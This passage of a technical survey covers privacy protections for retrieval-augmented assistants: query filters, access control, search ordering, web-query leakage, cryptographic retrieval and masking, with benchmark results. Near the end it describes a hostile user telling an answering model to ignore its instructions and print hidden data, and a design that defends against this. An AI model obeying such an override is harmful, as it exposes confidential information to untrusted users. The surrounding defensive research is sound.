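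The test set had 103 safe queries, 101 sensitive queries that named an internal project, and 90 sensitive queries that did not. One of the unnamed ones asked why a door bracket had to move, which hints at a structural weakness. Treating "sensitive" as the class to catch, the results were:

| Test queries | Classifier | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe, and sensitive with project names | Filter | 99.01% | 97.09% |
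| All | Filter | 74.35% | 97.93% |
| All | Human expert | 76.44% | 92.99% |

The filter caught 142 of the 191 sensitive queries, which gives the 74.35% average over both kinds. It caught 100 of the 101 with project names, so it must have caught only 42 of the 90 without them, or 47%.

If a company's staff send 2,000 confidential queries in the same mixture, 2,000 × (1 − 0.7435), or about 513, will pass unnoticed. That number falls to about 20 if every query names a project and rises to about 1,070 if none does. A company therefore needs to know how often its own staff name projects in their queries before it can use the overall rate of 0.7435.

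The human expert did little better, so some of the labels may be debatable. Still, the filter wrongly flagged only 3 of the 103 safe queries, which suggests that its threshold for flagging was too high. If exposing a query is much worse than doing without GPT-4o's background document, a lower threshold would be better, even if it flagged many more safe queries.

Judges preferred SecMulti-RAG's reports to those of a system that used only internal documents, and human judges chose them in 56% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of the value of the outside model, GPT-4o, because the system retrieved the experts' reports for all 135 test queries but a document by GPT-4o for only 38.

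*QueryShield* (Ramrakhiyani, Myalil and colleagues, 2025) also checks queries before they are sent to an outside model, but it offers the user a safer wording instead of just blocking them. The researchers labelled 1,500 queries by hand and rewrote the 464 sensitive ones. Models fine-tuned on this data detected sensitive queries with an F1 of 0.91 to 0.92. Mistral-7B scored 0.55 and GPT-4o-mini 0.67 when given only instructions and a few examples. A small model trained on a company's own examples may therefore be a better filter than a larger general one, and it can run in-house.

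The rewriting was less complete, since a classifier still judged roughly one in ten of the rewritten queries to be sensitive. The method also works best when the sensitive part can be removed from the question, as a client's name often can. The question about the door bracket has no such part because the whole question is confidential.

A system can also send a sensitive query to a more trusted model instead of blocking or rewriting it. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling* (Langiu, 2026) proposes that a local model assess the remaining risk in each prompt and route the prompt to one of four tiers: free public services, standard commercial services, services in a jurisdiction with suitable privacy law, and the organisation's own or dedicated machines. A sensitive query would then still get an answer, perhaps from a weaker model. The local model remains a point of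 failure because any secret it overlooks goes to a less trusted tier.

### Using a language model to enforce roles

*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) goes further than these filters and uses a language model for access control itself. The model receives plain-language descriptions of each role and judges both the user's question and the finished answer, so a company could change a role by rewriting its description. The researchers tested the system on 603 spells from Dungeons & Dragons, with character classes such as Wizard and Cleric as the roles. It was supposed to block 261 of the 389 test questions.

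With the best of four models, ARBITER reached an F1 of 0.89. A static filter, which matches the user's role against each document's tags, scored 0.93 to 0.94. Despite this small gap, ARBITER let through about 23 forbidden questions and the static filter about 5, because their recall with the same model was 0.91 and 0.98. When the model judged only the question and not the answer, recall fell to 0.60 and about 104 got through. Judging by their precision, both systems also blocked roughly a quarter of the questions they should have allowed.

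The comparison probably overstates ARBITER's advantage. The static filter's errors came from a similarity cut-off that excluded relevant documents, and from the model answering from its own knowledge of the game. A model that has never seen X's contract couldn't make the second kind of error. Lorenzo and colleagues did not measure the delay from the extra model calls, and they acknowledge that the gap could matter where security requirements are strict. A filter like ARBITER's is useful as an additional check on the router's side, where its mistakes can't override the permission rules.

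### What the routing record reveals

A log of routing decisions can reveal what people asked about even if it omits the text of their questions. In *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, Chen (2026) studied routers that choose which language model answers each question. Twenty decisions by a router that balances cost against quality distinguished people who often asked medical questions from people who asked none with an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing. For a router that sorts questions by subject, the AUC was 0.92, which Chen considers an upper estimate. The medical labels were unreliable, so both results are exploratory.

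Store routing records can directly reveal the subject of a query. An entry might read "legal group, confidential store, customer X", and forty such entries in one afternoon would suggest a dispute. In at least six of the eleven logging systems Chen surveyed, operators can record the chosen model and the caller even when content logging is off. The access rules for the company's logs should therefore cover routing records too.

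### Questions that are only partly permitted

Questions to a database are often only partly permitted. For example, X's account manager might ask how X's discount compares with Y's. *Beyond Document Retrieval* gives three options: refuse the whole question, answer the permitted part and explain what is missing, or ask the user to narrow the question. The explanation matters most for totals. If the manager asks how many pumps the company sold last year and the database counts only X's orders, an answer with no explanation will look complete but be far too low. As with any refusal, the explanation must not confirm that Y is a customer.

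The same paper compares two assistants on 21 invented questions. One turned each question directly into a database query, broke the access policy seven times, and reached the right outcome for 43% of the questions. The other checked permissions first, never broke the policy, and reached the right outcome for 95%. Both received the same ready-made interpretation of each question, so the test did not cover mistakes in working out which data a question needs.

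*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) treats a question as permitted if some database query can answer it using only tables and columns that the user may see, and otherwise requires a refusal. The assistant therefore shouldn't refuse just because its first query used a forbidden column. If X's order count appears in both the finance table and the delivery table, a user with access to the delivery table should get the answer from there. This could matter often, because in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) most of the artificial roles could see only a small fraction of the columns.

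Permission can also depend on how a query uses a column. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) defines four policies: public, condition-only, aggregation-only and hidden. Under an aggregation-only policy, the account manager could see the average discount across all customers but not Y's own. A query can use a condition-only column to select rows but can't return its values.

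Both intermediate policies can leak discounts through repeated questions. If an average covers only X and Y, a manager who knows X's discount can calculate Y's. If discounts are condition-only but customer names are visible, a manager can find Y's discount to within a percentage point by asking which customers get more than 10%, then more than 11%, and so on. The company can require every average to cover a minimum number of customers and reserve condition-only access for columns that users couldn't exploit this way.

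## Answering questions that need both stores

Answering "Does this recall notice affect units we sold to X?" requires both stores, and the order of the searches affects how much information the host of the public store receives. If the assistant searches the public store first, it fetches the notice and looks up the faulty serial numbers in X's delivery records. Public text enters the confidential store, but no confidential text reaches the public host. If the assistant searches the delivery records first, it retrieves a page of serial numbers, dates and site addresses and uses it to search for notices that apply. The public host then receives that page or a query made from it.

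Many systems do this automatically through multi-hop retrieval, in which software searches several times and builds each new search from the results of the previous one. The system that Arora and colleagues tested appends each of the k passages from the first round to the question, searches again with all k combined texts, and keeps the best k of the k² resulting pairs. On questions that need two Wikipedia articles, the second round raised the share of exactly right answers by 26.4 percentage points. In newer assistants, a language model usually writes each query. These queries seldom carry whole passages outside the company, but they can easily include a name or figure from one.

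### Public searches first

Arora and colleagues' framework, Public-Private Autoregressive Information Retrieval (PAIR), applies Bell and LaPadula's ban on writing data from a higher security level to a lower one. A search of the public store counts as a write to it, so a program that has read confidential text may no longer search it. Confidential passages therefore never leave the company's own machines, so public searches have to come before confidential ones. A question that confidential documents alone can answer also never goes to the public host.

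A system often can't tell in advance which questions those are, because many questions describe people and companies without naming them. In their tests, Arora and colleagues therefore enforced the second rule by searching only the confidential store. The table shows which questions the system can still answer under each restriction.

| Evidence needed, in order | Example | Public searches first | Confidential store only |
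| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public, then public | Does the latest service bulletin change the manual's advice on error 12? | Yes | No |
| Public, then confidential | Which of the recalled serial numbers did X receive? | Yes | No |
| Confidential, then confidential | Did the person who signed X's contract also approve X's discount? | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential, then public | Is there a newer manual for the pump model that X bought? | No | No |

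Running public searches first protects the documents but not the question, and the recall question mentions X by name. Arora and colleagues suggest splitting such questions and sending out only the public part, but they left this for future work. In the recall example, "Which serial numbers does this recall notice cover?" would be sent out, and "Which of these did X receive?" would stay in-house.

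Splitting doesn't help with the last row of the table, because the public search depends on a confidential fact, the model that X bought. A company can sometimes hide that fact by requesting more than it needs. If the assistant fetches the current manuals for all twenty pump models and picks the right one in-house, the host doesn't learn which one it needed. This works for a short product list but not for a search of the whole web.

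### What the rules cost in accuracy

To measure the loss in performance, Arora and colleagues built ConcurrentQA, a set of 18,439 questions. Its public store is 5.2 million passages from Wikipedia, and its "private" store is 47,000 passages from the Enron emails. Paid workers saw two related passages and wrote a question that needed both. For example, an email says that San Francisco generates power at the Hetch Hetchy dams, and Wikipedia gives the city's population. The question asks for the population of the city that generates power at those dams.

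Another, easier test used only Wikipedia, randomly split into a public half and a private half. The figures are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the expected wording.

| Restriction | Wikipedia in two halves | ConcurrentQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.3 | 45.0 |
| Public searches first | 56.3 | 36.1 |
| Confidential store only | 33.1 | 19.1 |

The losses came from the restrictions, not from keeping two stores. When the system took the best k passages from each store and then kept the best k overall, it scored 45.0, the same as with one combined store.

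A system that must search public documents before emails cannot answer questions like "What year was the company that employed Mr. Janac as general manager founded?" The company's name is in an email, and after reading it the system may not look the company up in Wikipedia. The system can still identify California's senior senator from Wikipedia and then search the emails for that senator's deputy campaign manager. A system limited to the emails cannot answer either question, but it can still answer ones that need only emails, such as which investor in one start-up also had a partner on another's board.

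The test probably understates the harm to the questions that the order rule blocks. About a quarter of the test questions needed an email and then Wikipedia. On a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words, the unrestricted system got 61.7 on these questions and 53.0 overall. Losing them all would have lowered the overall score by 61.7 ÷ 4, or about 15 points, but it fell by only 10, probably because the system sometimes found the Wikipedia passage directly from the question. Arora and colleagues saw keyword search do this often, and they note that the workers who wrote the questions could see the passages and may have reused their wording. Staff who haven't seen the document can't reuse its wording, so their questions won't help the search in this way.

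These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the 2022 answering model could only copy a phrase from a passage and today's models would score higher in every row. But a better model still can't read a document that a rule prevents it from fetching, so the gap between the rows would not disappear. Its size depends on how many questions need a confidential document first and then a public one. ConcurrentQA has an even mix, which is not evidence of the mix at any particular company. An auditor could estimate a company's mix by taking a hundred of its staff's own questions that need both stores and counting how many go from confidential to public.

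### What an observer learns from web queries

Assistants that search both public and confidential sources are now common products. OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research* describes models that search the public web by default and can also use a company's private data. *MosaicLeaks* measures how much such an assistant reveals when nothing restricts the order of its searches.

The benchmark contains 3,403 questions in 1,001 chains, where each answer supplies a detail that the next question depends on. Of these chains, 790 mix a company's internal documents with web pages, 207 use only internal documents and 4 use only the web. The internal documents are artificial and belong to three invented companies. According to the benchmark's list of patterns, 709 chains contain a web question directly after an internal one, and PAIR would block all of these. Yet the researchers designed the chains so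 that an assistant can solve them without revealing anything confidential. PAIR is stricter than necessary here because it checks only where a query came from, not what it contains.

A language model plays the observer, who might be the search provider or someone with access to its logs. It sees every web query in order, but not the internal documents, the assistant's reasoning or its answers. *MosaicLeaks* distinguishes three levels of leakage:

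- Intent: the observer guesses what the assistant was trying to find out.
- Answer: given a question about the company's private documents, the observer answers it correctly.
- Full information: the observer states a true private fact without a question to prompt it.

The main measure is the share of chains in which the observer recovered at least part of a private fact at either of the last two levels. Guessing the intent doesn't count. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 344 chains from a company that did not appear in its training.

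| | No extra training | Trained for task success | Trained for task success and privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole chain solved | 48.7% | 59.3% | 58.1% |
| Headline leakage | 34.0% | 51.8% | 6.5% |
| Intent | 51.1% | 63.5% | 24.2% |
| Answer | 18.7% | 28.5% | 3.5% |
| Full information | 11.7% | 17.1% | 0.6% |
| Web queries per chain | 3.8 | 7.4 | 5.1 |

Training the model only for success made it search the web more, which gave the observer more queries to learn from. A company that improves its assistant by rewarding good answers could therefore increase leakage without noticing. The privacy-trained model also searched the web more than the untrained one, so its lower leakage must come from how it worded its queries. After privacy training, 16.8% of queries named the company, down from 42.9%, and 5.3% contained a percentage, down from 17.3%.

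These rates do not predict those in ordinary use. When building the chains, the researchers kept only questions whose sample web queries included the previous answer, so the benchmark favours questions likely to make an assistant leak. The observer also sees one task's queries in isolation, whereas a real search provider would see them mixed with everyone else's.

A model can also have a low leakage rate because it rarely searches, so the rate means little without the success rate. Gemma-3-4B-IT, another small model, leaked on only 0.7% of chains before training, but it made 0.3 web queries per chain and solved 7.4% of chains. After privacy training, it leaked on 3.7% because it had started to search.

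### The reward behind the privacy training

During training, the assistant plans a batch of web queries, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A batch earns 1.25 points if it finds the document that holds the answer and 0.25 if it only searches the right kind of source. Once the assistant has the document, it earns 1 point for not searching again.

A penalty for leakage comes off this score. Running the full observer on each batch would be too expensive, so a small classifier estimates P, the probability that someone could recover a private fact from a set of queries. The penalty is the larger of two costs:

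direct cost = max(0, P(this batch) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, P(all batches) − max(P(all batches without this one), 0.5))

"All batches" means those for the current question and the one before it. Suppose the earlier queries have P = 0.3 and the new batch has P = 0.4 on its own, but together they have P = 0.8. The direct cost is zero, because neither the classifier nor a human reviewer would flag the new batch by itself. The mosaic cost is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the batch loses 0.3 points for what it reveals when combined with the earlier queries.

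Both penalties help reduce leakage. Headline leakage was 15.1% with only the direct penalty and 14.5% with only the penalty on what a batch added in combination. Using both lowered it to 6.5% and barely changed the share of chains solved.

The penalty can't exceed 0.5, so a leaking batch that finds the right document still earns at least 0.75 points, more than a discreet batch that misses it. The training teaches the assistant to prefer a discreet query when one is enough, but it doesn't prevent every leak. The classifier also caught only 76.3% of leaking query sets in a separate test. A company that needs a guarantee that certain facts won't leak still has to put a filter or an ordering rule outside the model.

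### Prompts, name filters and stronger observers

Telling the model to avoid revealing private information takes far fewer resources than training it, but the effect varies. With a privacy prompt, leakage fell from 9.7% to 1.9% for Gemma4-31B-IT and from 34.0% to 25.5% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but stayed at about 40% for StepFun-3.5-Flash. The prompt worked mostly by making models search the web less, and the share of chains the Qwen model solved fell from 48.7% to 44.5%. Gemma4-31B-IT was also the most accurate of the six untrained models, solving 63.6% of chains without the prompt, so good answers don't require queries that leak private information.

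Software can also delete entities, such as names and dates, from each web query before it is sent. *MosaicLeaks* tested one filter that removes only the company's name and any entities the assistant has already seen in internal documents, and another that removes every entity it recognises.

| Filter on web queries | Untrained model: leakage | Untrained model: chains solved | Privacy-trained model: leakage | Privacy-trained model: chains solved |
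| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.0% | 48.7% | 6.5% | 58.1% |
| Entities seen in internal documents | 11.6% | 48.8% | 2.0% | 57.5% |
| All entities | 3.8% | 42.5% | 1.1% | 52.6% |

The narrower filter is the most useful result here for a company that rents its model and can't retrain it. It removed two-thirds of the leakage with no measurable harm, because web searches seldom need the names in internal documents. Removing every entity does more harm, since a search for a recall notice needs the name of the pump.

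These figures depend on how capable the observer is. On a sample of 100 chains, the researchers replaced StepFun-3.5-Flash with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 as both observer and judge. Headline leakage rose from 38.3% to 52.0% for the untrained model, from 49.7% to 75.7% for the model trained only on the task, and from 7.3% to 14.3% for the privacy-trained model. The ranking stayed the same, but the privacy-trained model's leakage nearly doubled. Opus may have guessed better, judged more leniently, or both. It also identified the intent behind 75.7% of the privacy-trained model's chains, compared with 19.0% for StepFun. The training hides particular facts fairly well, but a capable observer can usually still tell what the company is looking into.

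Web addresses need the same care as queries, because an assistant can leak a secret by putting it in an address and opening the page. OpenAI lets its agents open a link automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already recorded that exact address as public. An address made up to carry X's serial numbers would fail that check, but the choice of which public page to open can still reveal the subject.

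### Keeping a local copy

If the company runs the public store in-house, the assistant can search the two stores in either order. Running it in-house is practical for collections much larger than one manufacturer's manuals. The vectors for 8.8 million passages, with 768 four-byte numbers per vector, take up about 27 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

But a copy goes out of date. A recall notice published this morning won't be in last night's copy, so the assistant may tell X's account manager that no notice applies. The company should download all new notices on a fixed schedule, every hour if necessary. If it updated the copy only when someone asked a question, the timing and choice of downloads would reveal part of what the copy was meant to hide.

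### Rewriting the query

When a local copy isn't practical, the company can change what it sends. Much of the research on this concerns requests to outside language models rather than search engines, but the task is similar. In *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024), a small model on the user's own machine wrote a less revealing prompt for a stronger outside model, then combined the reply with the original request. For 85.5% of real requests from chatbot users, the answers were at least as good as the outside model's own, while the prompts contained 7.5% of the personal details. A language model judged the quality and agreed with people only about two-thirds of the time.

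Looking for personal details is the wrong way to filter some requests, because whether a detail is needed depends on the task. In *Need to Know*, Huang, Cao and Yang (2026) give the example of a peanut allergy, which matters when someone asks for hiking snacks but not when they ask for help with a computer program. They built a benchmark of 3,167 requests, each labeled with the details the task needs and the sensitive details it doesn't. Answering the question about error 12 at X's new Leeds plant requires the pump and the error code, but not the customer or the town.

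They then trained a small rewriting model on these labels. A rewrite that leaks any unnecessary detail gets the lowest possible score, −1, however useful the rest is. This penalty is much harsher than the one in *MosaicLeaks*. A rewrite without leaks scores higher for each necessary detail it keeps. Without the privacy part of the reward, 49.7% of rewritten general requests leaked, compared with 8.0% under the full reward. Without the part for necessary details, the rewriter kept only 29.9% of them in medical questions, compared with 71.0% under the full reward.

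The table compares this rewriter with PAPILLON, with another prompt-based rewriter called PUFT, and with Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding and replacing personal information. "Leaks" is the share of requests that still contained an unnecessary sensitive detail. For general requests, quality is how often a judge found the answer at least as good as GPT-4o's answer to the original request.

| Method | General: leaks | General: quality | Medical: leaks | Medical: right answers |
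| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presidio | 89.6% | 89.2% | 1.8% | 64.2% |
| PAPILLON, with a local 7B model | 6.9% | 93.5% | 55.0% | 59.0% |
| PUFT, with a local 7B model | 7.6% | 96.0% | 20.3% | 49.0% |
| Huang and colleagues' rewriter, with a local 7B model | 8.0% | 95.3% | 4.2% | 62.0% |
| The local 7B model alone | None | 89.9% | None | 47.3% |

Only the trained rewriter does reasonably well in all four columns. Presidio beat it on the medical questions, presumably because the unnecessary details there were mostly of the kinds Presidio is designed to detect. But on general requests, the local model scored 89.9% without sending anything out, so a company should check whether it needs outside help before investing in a rewriter.

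The low leakage figures also cover only the details the benchmark marked as unnecessary. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check the rewrites more broadly, it flagged at least one kind of leak in 68.4% of their own system's output. In 39.6%, someone might identify the person by combining details that looked harmless separately. For example, a competitor would recognise X from a question about "a food company in Leeds with a new plant and forty pumps", even without the name. Some of the leaked details will be ones the task needed, so the two measurements don't necessarily conflict.

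Rewriters can also add sensitive details that the original request did not imply, which happened in about 7% of all rewrites across the methods tested. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address what the host can learn by linking several queries. A rewriter for an assistant that searches repeatedly would need something like the mosaic cost in *MosaicLeaks*, which takes earlier queries into account.

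### Hiding the query with cryptography

Private information retrieval lets a user fetch an item from a server without the server learning which one. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *PIR-RAG*, describe a fairly simple version. The host sorts its documents into groups by topic and publishes a summary vector for each group. The user's software compares the question with these summaries and picks the nearest group, say the third of four. It then sends the list (0, 0, 1, 0), with each number encrypted so that the host can't tell the 1 from the 0s. The host uses a form of encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and calculates

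0 × group 1 + 0 × group 2 + 1 × group 3 + 0 × group 4

The result is group 3, still encrypted. The user's software decrypts it and ranks its documents locally. The host has to include every group in the calculation, because skipping one would show that the user didn't want it. The host's work therefore grows with the size of the collection.

That made early systems slow. With 5,000 documents, a search in *PIR-RAG* took 16.84 seconds. In a separate test with growing collections, the download for one query reached 474 megabytes, because the user receives a whole group to get a few passages.

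Newer designs are much faster. In *PILLAR* (Nguyen, Trieu and colleagues, 2026), the user's software first narrows the search by keyword. It privately fetches rows from a lookup table that lists promising passages for each word, then ranks those passages by meaning on the user's own machine. It always requests the same number of rows, so the host can't tell how many words the question contains. The table compares this version, called PILLAR-Bin, with PACMANN, an earlier system that moves step by step through a network of similar passages. Both searched 8.8 million passages over a simulated internet connection.

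| System and setting | Time per search | Recall@10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PILLAR-Bin, fastest | 0.098 s | 0.234 |
| PILLAR-Bin, most accurate | 0.523 s | 0.374 |
| PACMANN, fastest | 0.293 s | 0.331 |
| PACMANN, most accurate | 1.727 s | 0.542 |

The 0.098-second search finds the right passage less than a quarter of the time, so its speed isn't a fair measure of how long private retrieval takes. PILLAR-Tree, a slower version that searches in several rounds, found better passages than PACMANN in less than half the time. A delay of about a second is tolerable for an assistant that takes several seconds to write an answer.

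The set-up is a bigger obstacle. The most accurate PILLAR-Tree settings needed more than 4.2 gigabytes of storage on the user's machine. In this type of protocol, the user's software also has to go through the whole collection once before the first search. *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that for PACMANN with 100 million vectors, this means downloading 59.6 gigabytes, plus 399.4 megabytes after every query to keep the stored data usable. A company that has downloaded the whole collection might as well keep it and search it locally, unless disk space is short.

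Private retrieval makes more sense when the host won't hand over its collection, as with a paid database of technical standards. Hua and colleagues designed their system for this case. The user's software adds random noise to a short code for the question and sends it to the host, which uses it to pick a shortlist of 500 to 3,000 passages. The host then scores the shortlist against an encrypted version of the exact question. The user unlocks only the few passages they are paying for, without revealing which ones. On 2.68 million passages, this added 0.38 seconds, or 6.5%, to the time for a complete answer, though the test used a very fast 10-gigabit connection.

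The faster method is less private because the host sees the noisy code. The noise makes similar questions hard to tell apart, but not questions on different topics. The host might not be able to tell which pump standard the manufacturer wanted, but it would know the question was about pumps. The formal guarantee is that a question is at most e^ε times as likely as a close neighbour to produce a given code (plus a tiny allowance in some versions). At ε = 16, one of the settings that Hua and colleagues compare, that factor is almost nine million. This guarantee is weak, so the case for the system depends more on their tests, in which attempts to reconstruct questions from the codes did much worse than without noise.

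All these protocols need the host's cooperation, since the host has to prepare its collection and run the matching software. The manufacturer can filter or rewrite its queries for any host, but it can't use these protocols with an ordinary web search engine. Even with encryption, the host in Hua and colleagues' system still sees which account is searching, when, and how many passages it takes. If the manufacturer gave each customer team its own account, the host could learn which team was busy, so the assistant should send all its searches through one shared account.

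## Masking what confidential retrieval returns

The passage with X's renewal date also describes a dispute with one of X's directors. Withholding the passage would leave the account manager's question unanswered, but sending all of it would show the model's provider far more than is necessary to answer the question. Masking lets the assistant use the passage after software removes the identifiers that the answer doesn't require.

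### Four ways to mask one sentence

Suppose X's file contains this sentence: "On 3 March Anna Reed of X asked Tom Hale for a 12% discount, and on 9 March Anna Reed accepted 10% for the Leeds plant." The percentages have to stay because staff ask about them. Software can treat the names, dates and places in four ways.

| Method | What the model receives |
| --- | --- |
| Deletion | On of asked for a 12% discount, and on accepted 10% for the plant. |
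| Type placeholders | On DATE PERSON of COMPANY asked PERSON for a 12% discount, and on DATE PERSON accepted 10% for the PLACE plant. |
| Consistent pseudonyms | On DATE-1 PERSON-1 of COMPANY-1 asked PERSON-2 for a 12% discount, and on DATE-2 PERSON-1 accepted 10% for the PLACE-1 plant. |
| Generalisation | In early March a manager at a customer asked an account manager for a 12% discount, and in early March a manager accepted 10% for a plant in northern England. |

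Each version can answer different questions:

| Question | Deletion | Type placeholders | Consistent pseudonyms | Generalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What discount did the customer accept? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the person who asked for 12% accept 10%? | No | No | Yes | Not reliably |
| Was this in the first quarter? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Who accepted the 10%? | No | No | Yes, once software restores the name | No |

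The last row works because pseudonyms are reversible. The company keeps a list on its own machines showing that PERSON-1 is Anna Reed, and its software puts the name back into the answer before X's account manager reads it. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) points out that one missed name defeats the method, and that the placeholders must appear unchanged in the model's answer. Its tests therefore count how many placeholders come back intact and, separately, how many the model made up.

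Realistic fake names are another kind of pseudonym. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, uses them because a bare type placeholder disrupts the text and lowers the quality of questions and answers generated from it. The toolkit gives a person the same fake name throughout one sample, then starts a new list for the next so that nobody can link samples. An assistant could keep one list per conversation. In a business assistant, though, if the software fails to restore a real name, the reader sees a plausible but wrong one, whereas a leftover "PERSON-1" is obviously a fault.

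*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on eleven benchmarks with and without consistent pseudonyms, restoring the original names before scoring. Pseudonyms typically lowered scores by less than 5 percentage points on several general benchmarks, but by 22 to 47 points on the benchmark that tests answering from retrieved documents. GPT-4o mini, one of the two strongest models, lost the most on that benchmark. In a further comparison using GPT-4o mini, methods that kept different entities distinct did much better than replacing every entity with the same marker. Telling the model that its input was anonymised made no clear difference.

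A company that masked selectively would probably see smaller losses than these, because the researchers masked every entity they detected, including ones the answer depended on. Their detector found just over 91% of the entities. If it detected each one independently at that rate, a passage with ten identifiers would be fully masked only about 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰).

### Where to mask

Software can mask the documents before indexing them, the passages after the search, or the finished answer. The table describes the case where the detector finds everything it should.

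| Masking point | Someone who copies the index | The model's provider | The reader of the answer | Search by a masked name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before indexing | Sees masked text | Sees masked text | Sees masked text | Fails |
| After the search | Sees everything | Sees masked text | Sees masked text | Works |
| In the answer | Sees everything | Sees everything | Sees masked text | Works |

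Masking before indexing protects the most, but it hides the same details from every reader. X's account manager can no longer get the purchasing manager's mobile number from the assistant, even with a good reason. The manufacturer can still keep X's file searchable by leaving "customer X" in each passage's label and masking only the text.

The Romanian government assistant that Mușetoiu describes uses this approach. Two rounds of masking replaced details in its past support tickets with typed placeholders, and the second round alone made 64,701 replacements in 81% of the tickets. The assistant's answers then improved. Before masking, the model sometimes copied an earlier beneficiary's details into a new answer, but with placeholders in the retrieved passages, it wrote a template for the technician to fill in.

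A check found none of the targeted patterns left, but it could not detect names outside those patterns. A test question later produced a technician's full name, because the list of names to mask came from usernames and omitted full names in email headers and signatures. The developers then collected 523 full names from email headers and workflow logs and masked them too.

Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026), in *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, compared masking before indexing with masking the answer. They used 300 BBC news articles, 300 Enron emails and 200 European Court of Human Rights cases, and asked GPT-4o mini to summarise each document and to list its private information. A judge model scored leakage from 0 to 100. The results for the emails were:

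| Method | Leakage: before indexing | Leakage: in the answer | Word overlap: before indexing | Word overlap: in the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | 31 | 38 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Type placeholders | 48 | 43 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Fake values | 30 | 18 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

ROUGE-L measures each summary's word overlap with the one GPT-4o mini wrote from the original document. Bodea and colleagues conclude that masking the answer preserves more usefulness but protects less. In all three collections, masking the answer did allow more leakage when the software used deletion, but it allowed less when the software used fake values.

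Word overlap also exaggerates the gap in usefulness. A masked answer is the original summary with a few words changed, so its overlap is bound to be high, while a new summary of a masked document would use different words even if it were just as good. On a measure of similar meaning, deletion scored 0.79 when applied before indexing and 0.84 when applied to the answer.

The leakage scores also need careful interpretation. Deletion and type placeholders remove the same entities, found by the same software, yet their scores before indexing are 31 and 48. The judge's instructions listed placeholders among the private details to look for, which probably explains much of the difference.

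The study also directed each search to the right document, so it did not test whether masking makes documents harder to find. It did not test masking search results before they reach the model, the step that matters most to a company that rents its model.

### Masking only some identifiers

Zhu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Entities are Created Equal*, try to reduce the damage to search by masking only the riskiest entities before indexing. Their system, TRIP-RAG, gives each entity a priority:

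priority = privacy risk − 0.5 × topical relevance − 0.4 × knowledge divergence

Privacy risk measures how much safer the text becomes when the entity is masked, as judged by a small model trained on 200 labelled examples. Topical relevance measures how close the entity's vector is to the document's, and knowledge divergence measures how far the document's vector moves when the entity is masked. TRIP-RAG generalises every entity whose priority exceeds a threshold, set at 0.2675 for the Enron emails. In a medical example, it changed "32 year old male" to "a certain age a gender" but kept the medicine names.

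With invented scores, the manufacturer's file might come out like this:

| Entity | Risk | Relevance | Divergence | Priority | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A technician's name | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.46 | Masked |
| The pump model | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.50 | Kept |
| X's name | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.09 | Kept |

The last row shows a risk in the method. A customer's name can be both the most sensitive word in a passage and the most useful one for finding that passage, and the formula may then keep the name. A company can prevent this with a rule that always masks customer names.

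Zhu and colleagues tested TRIP-RAG on more than 100,000 patient-doctor conversations and on 70,000 questions and answers based on the Enron emails. They measured leakage with Zeng and colleagues' extraction attack. Recall@5 here is the share of the five passages found in the original collection that the search still finds after masking. The ranges cover three encoders.

| Method | Leakage: medical | Leakage: Enron | Recall@5: medical | Recall@5: Enron |
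| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.23 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 |
| Generalising every entity | Not reported | Not reported | 0.51–0.52 | 0.41–0.46 |
| Random replacement of entities | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.44–0.48 | 0.50–0.60 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.18–0.24 | 0.39–0.50 |
| TRIP-RAG | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.68–0.78 | 0.70–0.74 |

TRIP-RAG roughly halves the leakage from the emails and harms search much less than the other methods do. But a leakage rate of 0.33 is still high, and search misses more than a quarter of the email passages it used to find. Zhu and colleagues report a recall loss below 35%, but with one encoder the loss reached 39% for the single best medical passage.

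They also describe the protection as comparable to full anonymisation, but give no leakage rate for generalising every entity, which is the natural comparison. Their entity detector sometimes missed names in unusual positions, and the evaluation counted only the entities the detector found, so real leakage is probably higher for every method.

### Disclosure rules outside the answering model

Masking after the search can follow rules that change from one user or month to the next. Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *SD-RAG*, let a company write such rules in ordinary language, for example "hide the names of patients". Their system works as follows:

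1. While indexing, it attaches each rule to the passages most similar to it.
2. When a question arrives, it retrieves the relevant passages and ranks the rules attached to them.
3. A redacting model applies the top rules to the passages without seeing the user's question.
4. A second model receives the redacted passages and the question, and writes the answer.

The third step is the most important because a hostile user can tell the answering model to ignore its instructions and print everything, but the model no longer has the hidden details. Al Masoud and colleagues state the general principle that a model's prompt must not contain both unfiltered documents and unfiltered user input if an untrusted person will see the output.

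The test used 20 invented articles and two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3 8B. The privacy score is the share of relevant rules that the answer obeyed. Completeness measures how well the answer covers the facts in a safe reference answer. The baseline puts the rules, the passages and the question into one prompt.

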